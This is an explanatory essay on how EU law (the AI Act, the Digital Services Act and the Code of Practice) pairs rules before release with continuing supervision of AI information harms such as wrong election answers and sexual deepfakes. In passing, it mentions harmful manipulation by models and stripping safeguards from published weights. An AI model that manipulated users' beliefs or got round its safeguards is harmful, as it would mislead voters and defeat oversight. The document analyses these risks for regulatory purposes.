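# Pairing pre-deployment AI rules with continuing supervision of information harms

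## Information harms and the two kinds of rule

Much of the public uses AI systems to answer questions, summarise search results and make pictures, and the output can damage public knowledge and debate. An information harm is damage caused by what people see, hear or read, such as a false answer or a fabricated photograph. Lawmakers can act against these harms with two kinds of rule. A pre-deployment duty binds a developer before a system or feature reaches its users. Continuing supervision means repeated risk assessment, monitoring, audit and enforcement while the service is in use. The European Union has both, chiefly in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them are built on, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. People who study these laws disagree about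 whether either kind of rule is enough on its own, and some doubt that information should be supervised this way at all.

In June 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of that year's US election as 4 November, when the correct date was 3 November. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the error. The study, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, tested models from six developers with questions about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and 12 percent could have misled a voter badly enough to affect the vote. These figures are probably higher than they would be for the whole country, because the group chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. It also asked each question only once.

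Other tests have found the same sort of error at different rates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, puts the share of outdated or inaccurate answers on voting logistics at 13.9 percent across seven chatbots in October, with 5.9 percent liable to mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In Britain, the think tank Demos tested five services on one day before the 2026 Scottish election, and Lepper (2026) reports that more than a third of the answers contained factual errors. One chatbot invented a candidate and another answer included a made-up expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer. These tests don't measure how many people acted on a faulty answer.

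A voter who trusts the wrong year's rules can miss a deadline or send in an incomplete application, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. Such a harm can be grave and still affect only one person. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT wrongly connected to child murder. They would still class this as an individual harm if such cases stay exceptional.

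Harm to a society needs something further. Hacker and colleagues look at four features: how much of the society the damage reaches, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual ones, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it spreads from one part of a connected system to others. Where false answers reach people on a large scale and wear away their trust in shared sources of fact, the three researchers speak of a systemic risk, meaning a risk to society or its institutions beyond isolated harm to individuals. (The two EU laws each specify the term differently.)

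The election test showed some signs of this. Five of the six models gave the same outdated deadline for Arizona voters to confirm a disputed ballot signature. They said five business days after the election, but the law for 2026 allows five calendar days. A voter who tried a second chatbot would quite likely have got the same wrong answer. Across all the models, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish ones. Finding that gap requires comparing hundreds of answers, since it isn't visible in a single conversation.

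### Four kinds of information harm

False or misleading answers are the most familiar information harm, and many of them contain no false statement. When the models did worse in Spanish, roughly 64 percent of the decline came from answers that had the core fact right but left out an exception, a deadline or a step that the voter needed. The models handled hoaxes much better. When asked leading questions based on false or disputed claims about elections, they refuted the claim in 91 percent of English answers and affirmed it in about 1 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues regard this as a best case, because they used single questions about controversies that journalists had already covered heavily. Still, on this evidence the models are more likely to mishandle a routine question about postal ballots than one about a famous fraud claim.

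Persuasion and manipulation can do harm even when every statement is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who wanted to keep a Republican candidate for mayor out of the top two places in an open primary and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for strategic advice. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. It would be odd to call one such exchange a harm, because the voter asked for the advice. The worry is that one system could give the same advice to a great many voters in the same race, or steer people who never asked. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a test by NPR, four of five chatbots gave lists of candidates to vote for. Such lists don't show how much the advice changes votes.

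A third kind consists of fabricated images and impersonation. The AI Act uses the term "deep fake" for an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles a real person, place or event, and that would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice that announces a changed polling place would qualify, as would a sexual image of a real person who never posed for it. With sexual images, the individual and social harms are hard to separate. Each image injures the person it depicts, but Hacker and colleagues also treat the sexual images that the chatbot Grok produced on the social platform X as a systemic case, because the model and the platform together made the abuse possible on an industrial scale. The EU legislature reasoned similarly when it banned systems of this type in the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

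The hardest information harm to notice is news sources' loss of visibility. When a chatbot or a search summary answers a question directly, it also selects which sources the reader will see, if any. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results. In their own test, Instagram and Facebook, both of which Meta owns, made up 99 percent of the social media links that Muse Spark gave in answer to disputed claims. YouTube, which Google owns, made up 77 percent of those from Google's Gemini. One in six Spanish answers to these questions had no links at all. Citing social media had no clear relation to accuracy, so a check for errors would miss this steering. A count of links can't establish whether news publishers lose readers as a result. The CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute,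 notes that the DSA obliges the largest services to assess their effects on media freedom and pluralism, including the visibility of content, while the AI Act does not expressly regulate either pluralism or disinformation.

### Model, system and service

When a chatbot gives the wrong date, the answer comes through a model, a system and a service. The model is the trained program that produces text or images. The AI Act classes it as a general-purpose AI model if it can do many different tasks and developers can build it into many products. The system is the product built on the model, with its instructions, filters, search tool and interface. The service is the channel that puts the output before the public, such as a social platform or a search engine. xAI uses the name Grok for both its Grok 4.3 model and the Grok chatbot, which is a system that runs on xAI's models. X is a service that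 carries the chatbot's output.

A fault can enter at any of these points. The model may have learned last cycle's rules. The system may fail to search the web, which seems to matter a good deal, since only a third of the answers without citations in the election test were complete. The official page the system finds is sometimes out of date. The service then determines how many people see the result.

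The distinction also affects how to read the tests. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developers' interfaces, which let software send questions to a model directly. These interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that the companies add to their consumer products. Meta offers no comparable access, so the researchers typed their questions into its chatbot by hand. They therefore warn against comparing Meta's results, which describe a finished system, directly with those of the other five developers, which describe something closer to the model itself.

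The AI Act places duties on people and companies, including providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. A town council that adds a bought-in chatbot to its website is a deployer, while a resident who asks the chatbot about polling hours is neither a deployer nor a provider. A company that builds its own product on another firm's model becomes a provider of the system, but not of the model.

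The DSA starts from the service instead, and its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, which reports on a study for the European Parliament, describes the DSA as governing the services through which information circulates and the AI Act as governing many of the systems that make those services work. Some products now fall under both. The newest example is ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users.

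### Rules before release and rules after it

When a rule applies matters because a correct answer can become wrong without any change to the model. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from 4 August to 21 July. In June, Muse Spark still gave the August date, which a test in December 2025 would have marked correct.

Broadly, the AI Act focuses on what a provider must do before a product reaches the market, and the DSA on what a very large service must do while it operates. But each law also includes some duties of the other kind. The AI Act provides for post-market monitoring, in which providers collect experience from use and look for anything that needs correcting, and it requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Its new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent combines both kinds of duty. A provider may not release a system that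 foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without reasonable safeguards, and those safeguards include correcting misuse that people observe or report later. The DSA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires a risk assessment at least once a year, and also before a very large service launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

The two laws have also come into operation piecemeal.

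| Date | What begins | Law |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Duties for the first very large services | DSA |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | AI Act |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | AI Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images | AI Act, as amended |
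| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | AI Act, as amended |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | AI Act, as amended |

The enforcement power belongs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. Duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine began to apply on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The last two dates in the table are postponements. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the rules for the listed fields were due in August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Those for regulated products were due a year later. The EU postponed both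 partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. The delay matters here because the high-risk category includes systems intended to influence elections or individual votes, though an ordinary chatbot that gets a polling date wrong has no such purpose.

There are four positions on how to use these two kinds of rule. Supporters of control before release want developers to find and reduce serious risks before the public is exposed, since large-scale damage is hard to undo. Others prioritize supervision after release because they think information harms depend on how people use a service and how its output spreads. A third group would combine the two, arguing that each catches problems the other misses and that the findings of one should inform the other. Critics of supervising information as a systemic risk argue that the idea is too vague to restrain official influence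 over lawful speech, and they want the law to address specific illegal acts instead.

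## The case for control before release

The main reason for control before release is that some information harms can't be undone. A sexual image goes on circulating after the company has withdrawn the tool that made it, and authorities rarely rerun an election because voters had the wrong dates. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't be undone either, because anyone can download a copy, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can't recall those copies, even if it offers a better version. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, takes account of this by requiring developers to guard a model's weights against theft only until they publish or delete them.

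Faults are also usually easiest to fix before launch. The developer can still clean the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or leave a feature out, and a single correction carries over to every product built on the model. After launch, the same fault may be present in many products. Hacker and colleagues describe one language model underlying hundreds of applications, so that a systematic error spreads into hiring, lending and content moderation. The advantage of early repair is smaller for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can change its filters for all users at once. Work before launch also cannot correct a fact that changes later, such as the date of Arizona's primary.

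Advocates can also argue that control before release is better for free speech. Officials who supervise a chatbot's answers will eventually have to judge whether some statement about a candidate is misleading, while officials who review the product can ask whether the developer tested it and whether its filters work. The advantage is real for sexual deepfakes, where the questions are whether the image is realistic and whether the person consented. It is smaller for manipulation, because a tester has to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins before scoring a model on it.

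### Proposals for a licence

A common model for licensing AI is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a similar agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016) and developed the idea in a 2017 law review article of the same name. His agency would classify algorithms by complexity, set standards for their performance and design, and require some disclosure. It would also forbid the sale of certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the company had shown that the product was safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt saw no cause for concern in most software, including programs that predict which films people will like.

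Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits for damages are inadequate for controlling programs whose failures even their makers struggle to explain. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a quiz question in the category "U.S. Cities", its engineers could offer only likely explanations and had no ready way to stop it from repeating the mistake. Tutt also pointed out that the United States created the FDA, and later expanded its powers, after several serious tragedies. He wanted lawmakers to think about algorithms before algorithms caused tragedies too.

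Tutt thought it might be almost impossible to know in advance when such a program will fail. If so, a trial before sale may miss the failure. A trial can also reproduce a drug's intended use, but people use a chatbot for whatever they like. Tutt's leading examples were self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and his proposal fits physical safety better than public debate.

The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale came closer to addressing information harms in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). They proposed that the law presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer justifies it, partly by showing that it is not inaccurate, unfair or discriminatory. Regulators would begin with the largest firms' most troubling practices and reach smaller firms gradually, if at all. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they argued for licences, saying that rules that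 react to harm had already failed vulnerable people, who suffered from foreseeable problems and had little or no recourse.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) applied similar thinking to the most capable general-purpose models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after deployment, and that the abilities are hard to contain once they begin to spread. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and enforcement, possibly through licensing. The standards would include risk assessment before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

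Requiring approval may also lead companies to produce knowledge they would otherwise have little reason to pay for. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. The institute adds that drug companies have strong reasons to obey the law because they can't enter the market without approval, whereas a fine is often just "a budget line" for a rich technology firm.

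In the US Senate, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal licensing regime. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a tiered version, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Opponents saw licensing as a burden on the whole industry, and the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* described it as part of an "onslaught" of new regulation. People sympathetic to the FDA model also had doubts. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Congress did not pass the senators' plan. The EU adopted several duties that advocates of licensing had wanted, including risk assessment before release, but did not require a licence for general-purpose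 models.

### Harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice

The AI Act reserves its heaviest model duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Hacker and colleagues object that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, although large-scale manipulation or false answers could come from less advanced ones.

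According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which most of the relevant providers have signed, sets out one way of doing this. A signatory begins with a framework, a general account of how it assesses and limits systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

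The signatory then identifies the risks of the particular model. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks it must always examine, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of human control, and large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's chapter describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It gives special weight to long exchanges and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

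The most common information harm falls outside this definition, because a chatbot that gives every voter the same outdated deadline is hardly acting strategically. The chapter does list false content and risks to democratic processes among the examples that a signatory must draw on when it compiles its own list of further risks, and it lists a tendency to invent facts or obscure sources as a possible cause of risk. But a signatory could consider wrong election answers, conclude that they are not systemic, and assess them no further. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that risk regulation generally works well for harms that people can measure, such as threats to public health, and poorly for the slow loss of trust in sources of information.

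For each risk on its list, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One might involve a companion chatbot that nudges its users towards a political party over many conversations. These scenarios guide the tests, but companies are still working out what makes a scenario realistic. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories discussed this question at the third meeting of their taskforce and considered chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI content as possible settings.

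The next step is testing, for which the European Commission's chapter allows sets of questions, simulations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much the model adds to what people can do without it. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities and match the tools and settings in which people are likely to use it. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and for most risks they should have at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators normally take part. The signatory then uses the results to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. A label such as "moderate" is enough, so two companies' estimates may be hard to compare.

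The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For harmful manipulation, it has to define its own measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. One company might limit how often its model changes test subjects' minds, while another might measure how often its model deceives them and accept a higher rate. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigation measures and repeat the assessment. These measures could include filtering the output, training the model to refuse requests for targeted propaganda, or expanding access gradually, starting with vetted users.

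All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why it finds the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement and how it decided to go ahead. The report also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It is due by the time of release, but the company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. If the company later makes a deliberate change that undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office's permission at any of these steps.

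A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one can also take a lighter route that does not require outside evaluators. The earlier model may have come out before the Code and never gone through the full procedure. It can still serve as the comparison if the company understands it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Systems intended to influence votes

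The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has a separate entry for systems intended to influence elections or votes. The European Commission's *Recital 62* cites the danger of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy and the rule of law. The entry excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that schedules rallies.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including a chatbot that a party builds to win voters over, an application that matches a voter's views to a party, and a system that targets political advertising. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include a neutral chatbot that tells people when and where to vote on behalf of an election authority, and a program that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver.

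General chatbots are a harder case. The Commission's draft guidelines require that a system be specifically intended to affect voters' choice or turnout, not merely capable of it. But the draft exempts general-purpose systems only if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so openly. This matters because chatbots readily supplied lists of candidates in NPR's test.

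Providers have to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting a high-risk system on the market. For this, some providers of biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to certify products. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, election systems instead follow "internal control", which involves no notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check the design and development process. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider planned and documented them in advance. The Commission may bring in notified bodies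 later if internal control proves too weak.

Even this self-check has been postponed and is not compulsory until December 2027. The European Union also lets a provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off date keep supplying that type without new certification until the design changes significantly.

### Labels and the ban on intimate images

Two other sets of duties already apply to ordinary AI products. Article 50 of the AI Act covers disclosure, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm WSGR, sets out who must do what. Providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output, such as a watermark or metadata, so that software can detect its origin. Providers whose systems were on the market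 before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the mark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Such labels help against impersonation, because a listener who knows that a voice is synthetic is less likely to follow its instructions about a polling place. They do little against false answers, since a voter may know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe the date it gives. The duty to disclose deepfakes also does not cover people who make them for personal purposes, because they are not deployers under the Act. The provider's hidden mark may then be the only sign that an image is synthetic, and it helps only if the platform that carries the image checks for it.

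The ban in the European Union's AI Omnibus on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images goes further than a label because it can keep a product off the market. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, where the person has not given explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not release a system intended to make either kind of material, such as a "nudification" app. A general image tool is also banned if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

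Under the recitals, which explain the legislation, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Clean training data, refusals, output filters, abuse detection and a channel for complaints can all count. The duty to correct later misuse extends only as far as is reasonable given how the provider released the system. This limit matters for open-source tools, because their makers can't patch copies on other people's computers.

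This wording leaves some room for interpretation, because the article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while under the recital a sufficient reduction is enough. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 might satisfy the recital and still let through thousands of images on a service as large as X, where the chatbot Grok produced them in large numbers. The strictness of the test will depend on the first decisions under it.

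The ban is nonetheless the best example of a product rule that does not regulate opinion. The legislature acknowledged that it interferes with freedom of expression and defended it as narrow. It exempts cartoonish depictions, images made with consent, and edits that expose no more than the original did. An official who applies it never has to decide whether a picture is politically misleading.

### Self-assessment and the threat of sanctions

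The main objection to calling all this control before release is that the companies control themselves. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses its own risk tiers, decides whether the model stays within them and releases the model without anyone's approval. The provider of an election chatbot will certify itself. Hacker and colleagues note that critics have called the systemic-risk duties "risk theatre", an appearance of safety that leaves open which risks count. The criticism has some force for harmful manipulation, because outsiders have no agreed measure for judging whether a company's tier is too generous.

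Defenders reply that companies will take self-assessment seriously if they expect someone to check it later. The AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself and require mitigation measures. WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers can also be fined for giving inaccurate information or refusing access. The Model Report makes such checks easier because it records a company's reasons and sample results, so the company can't easily invent better ones after a scandal.

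The reply depends on the AI Office's willingness and ability to act. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the office had enough people and supported a proposal for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. The AI Now Institute's remark about fines also applies here, because a company can set money aside for a penalty it considers unlikely.

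Losing the product is harder to budget for. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a real threat for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which could disappear from the EU market within days. The threat is much weaker for a model with published weights, because the company can stop distributing it but copies that others have downloaded will keep working. Sanctions after release are therefore least able to replace approval for models with published weights, which give advocates of control before release their strongest argument.

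## The case for supervision after release

Nobody can recall every copy of a model once it is published, but much of what people make with it reaches the public through a few large platforms and search engines, which regulators can supervise. Google's search engine, for example, now demotes sites from which the company has removed a lot of fake explicit imagery. According to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), a year of such updates cut exposure to explicit image results by over 70 percent. The updates worked regardless of which model had made the images or whether its developer had tested it.

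A test before launch shows what a system can produce, but the damage also depends on how many people see the output, how prominently a platform ranks it and what users do with it. Nobody can observe those things until the product is in use. A fabricated video seen by 40 people is a nuisance, but the same video in ten million feeds on the eve of an election could be a systemic risk. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* applies this reasoning to X, whose recommender system (the software that picks and orders posts for each user) could promote images that Grok had made. KGI, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants risk assessments to draw on user surveys and the combined results of companies' product experiments, evidence that comes mostly from people already using the service.

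Products also keep changing. A company can alter a chatbot's instructions, search tool or underlying model at any time, so an assessment from before the launch may soon be out of date. Google, for example, launched AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, in the United States before the EU. It added some safeguards before the 2025 EU launch because of what it had learned from the American one. This made the product safer for EU users, but only after American users had encountered the faults. Supervision after release always has this drawback, which is easier to accept when the fault is a clumsy summary than when it is a sexual deepfake.

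A general duty to look for risks can also cover harms that the legislature never listed. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the DSA's list of risks doesn't mention chatbots. But it requires the largest services to assess "any systemic risks" from their design and use, so the Commission could open a case about Grok without waiting for a new law. The AI Act, by contrast, needed an amendment to ban systems that produce non-consensual intimate images.

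Some people argue that the EU should enforce the laws it has before adding more rules for AI. MediaLaws finds "ample legal bases for action" against sexual deepfakes in the DSA, data protection law, copyright, criminal law and people's rights over their own image, and regards enforcement as the main problem. It concedes that each of these laws deals with only part of the harm, and that victims have to report copy after copy. The argument is strongest for a service like X. A "nudification" app with a million users is too small for the DSA's heaviest duties, so better enforcement of those duties would not affect it.

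### The DSA's yearly cycle

The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act begin four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service has been designated as very large. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of December. Article 34 requires every assessment to cover four categories of risk, which are broad enough to include most information harms.

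| Risk category | An information harm that could belong to it |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | A sexual deepfake that national law prohibits |
| Negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism | Search summaries that draw readers away from news publishers |
| Negative effects on civic discourse, elections or public security | A chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline |
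| Negative effects on public health, minors or well-being, or in relation to gender-based violence | A fabricated video of a doctor advising against a vaccine |

For each risk, the company must consider the influence of its recommender system and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Language differences would include a gap like the one between English and Spanish answers in the American election test. According to the recitals, companies should also examine lawful information that contributes to a risk, and should judge each risk by its severity and probability. To judge severity, a company might consider how many people the harm could affect and whether it is reversible.

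The company repeats the assessment at least once a year and before it launches any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The DSA doesn't define "critical", and the European Commission has left the word out when describing the duty. MediaLaws argues that summarisation tools, image generators and chatbots may require a new assessment. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission's investigation covers whether X completed one before it added Grok's functions. A company making this assessment has an advantage over the developer of a new model, because it already knows the service's users and ranking system.

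Article 35 then requires mitigation measures, which are changes to a product or process that reduce an identified risk. They must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A company can redesign a feature, adjust its recommender system, hire moderators who speak a neglected language, or mark deepfakes prominently. An effective measure may still fail this test if it restricts the service unnecessarily, because the company must give particular weight to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. The regulator must also consider what the company can afford.

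The yearly cycle is too slow for an emergency. Under Article 36, the Commission can require companies to assess and reduce their contribution to a crisis if the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators cooperate, recommends it. The order can last three months and be extended by up to three more, and the company chooses the measures. A crisis means a serious threat to public security or public health, so widespread errors about polling dates would probably not qualify. The Commission can also order interim measures before it has finished its case if a suspected breach threatens users with serious and urgent damage.

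Article 42 requires the company to publish its assessment results, its mitigation measures and the report of its yearly independent audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but it must send the regulators the complete reports and explain the removals.

Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion, twice the maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A company that misleads the Commission can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover. The Commission must send a company preliminary findings before deciding that it has broken the law. The law professor Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, in effect a settlement.

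### A news chatbot on a video platform

Suppose a video platform with 100 million monthly users in the EU wants to add a chatbot that summarises news videos. The company decides that this could have a critical impact on elections and assesses the risk that summaries mislead voters. It scores severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two scores. The DSA does not prescribe this formula, and all the numbers here are invented.

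The company expects 20 million people a month to read the summaries. Some misled readers will miss a deadline and lose a vote that nobody can restore, so the company scores severity at 4. In a small pilot, 3 percent of the election summaries contained a serious error. At that rate, a million election summaries a month would include 30,000 misleading ones, and the company scores probability at 3. The inherent risk, or risk before mitigation, is 12 out of 16, which the company calls high.

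The company then changes the chatbot to link to the electoral authority instead of answering questions about how to vote, and every summary will now identify its source videos. Staff also test the chatbot in each official EU language. In a second pilot, the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, or 5,000 misleading summaries a month. The company lowers probability to 2 but leaves severity at 4, because losing a vote is as serious as before. The residual risk, which remains after mitigation, is 8 out of 16, or medium. Blocking every political summary would reduce it further, but the company decides this would be disproportionate because it would also keep accurate news from people who want it.

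The score depends heavily on how the company defines probability. A single summary now has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious error, which sounds fairly unlikely. But at least one serious error is almost certain in any month, both before and after the changes. A company that scored the monthly probability would therefore give it a 4 both times and get a score of 16 out of 16, even though the changes prevent 25,000 misleading summaries a month. Neither label is much use without the error rates.

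Multiplying severity by probability also gives a catastrophic but rare harm (4 × 1) the same score as a trivial but constant one (1 × 4). Google avoids this by giving severity more weight than probability.

The platform would have to publish the results of the assessment, its mitigation measures and any consultations with outside experts, but it might not publish the error rates. In its account of AI Overviews, Google describes filters, adversarial testing and a requirement that high-quality web pages support each summary. It calls "hallucinations", or invented facts, "very rare" but gives no figure. Publication can also come long after launch. Google published its report covering July 2024 to June 2025 in December 2025, earlier than the law required, so the public could have waited 17 months to read about a feature launched at the start of that period. The regulators don't have to wait,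 since they can request the supporting documents, which the company must keep for at least three years.

### Companies' scoring scales

Real companies' scales differ even more than the example suggests. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared the first two rounds of reports from social media companies. Snapchat scored severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five. Google gave no scale. The companies also disagreed about what makes a harm severe. Google considered how many people it would affect and whether anyone could remedy it, while TikTok also considered the kind of harm and the group that would suffer it.

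Pinterest rated the spread of illegal content as "possible" (2 out of 4) and "significant" (3 out of 4), which made the inherent risk medium. After accounting for its controls, it rated the residual risk low. Meta divided illegal content into several risks and gave each a numbered tier, with higher numbers for greater risk.

| Service and risk | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
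| Pinterest, illegal content | Medium | Low |
| Facebook, child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook, hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook, intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

All three Facebook risks are in the same tier, although one involves the abuse of children and another includes pirated films. Meta's controls may well be far stronger against the first, but readers can't tell that from the tiers alone. X numbers its tiers in the opposite direction: Tier 1 contains the critical and high residual risks, and Tier 3 the low ones. A "Tier 2" risk is near the bottom of the scale on Facebook but in the middle on X.

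Following one company over several years is somewhat easier. Google used the same basic method in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and X (2025) kept the method from its second assessment for its third. But a lower score may mean that the company has improved its product or only that it has rated itself more leniently.

### The disinformation code and the election guidelines

The phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is broad, so the EU has added two documents that clarify what it expects of companies. The first is the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary code with commitments on issues such as fake accounts, advertising revenue for disinformation, and fact-checking. The EU brought it into the DSA's framework in 2025. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials*, the Commission now uses the code as a benchmark for compliance, and companies must report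 on it in their yearly audits. Participation counts as one possible mitigation measure under Article 35.

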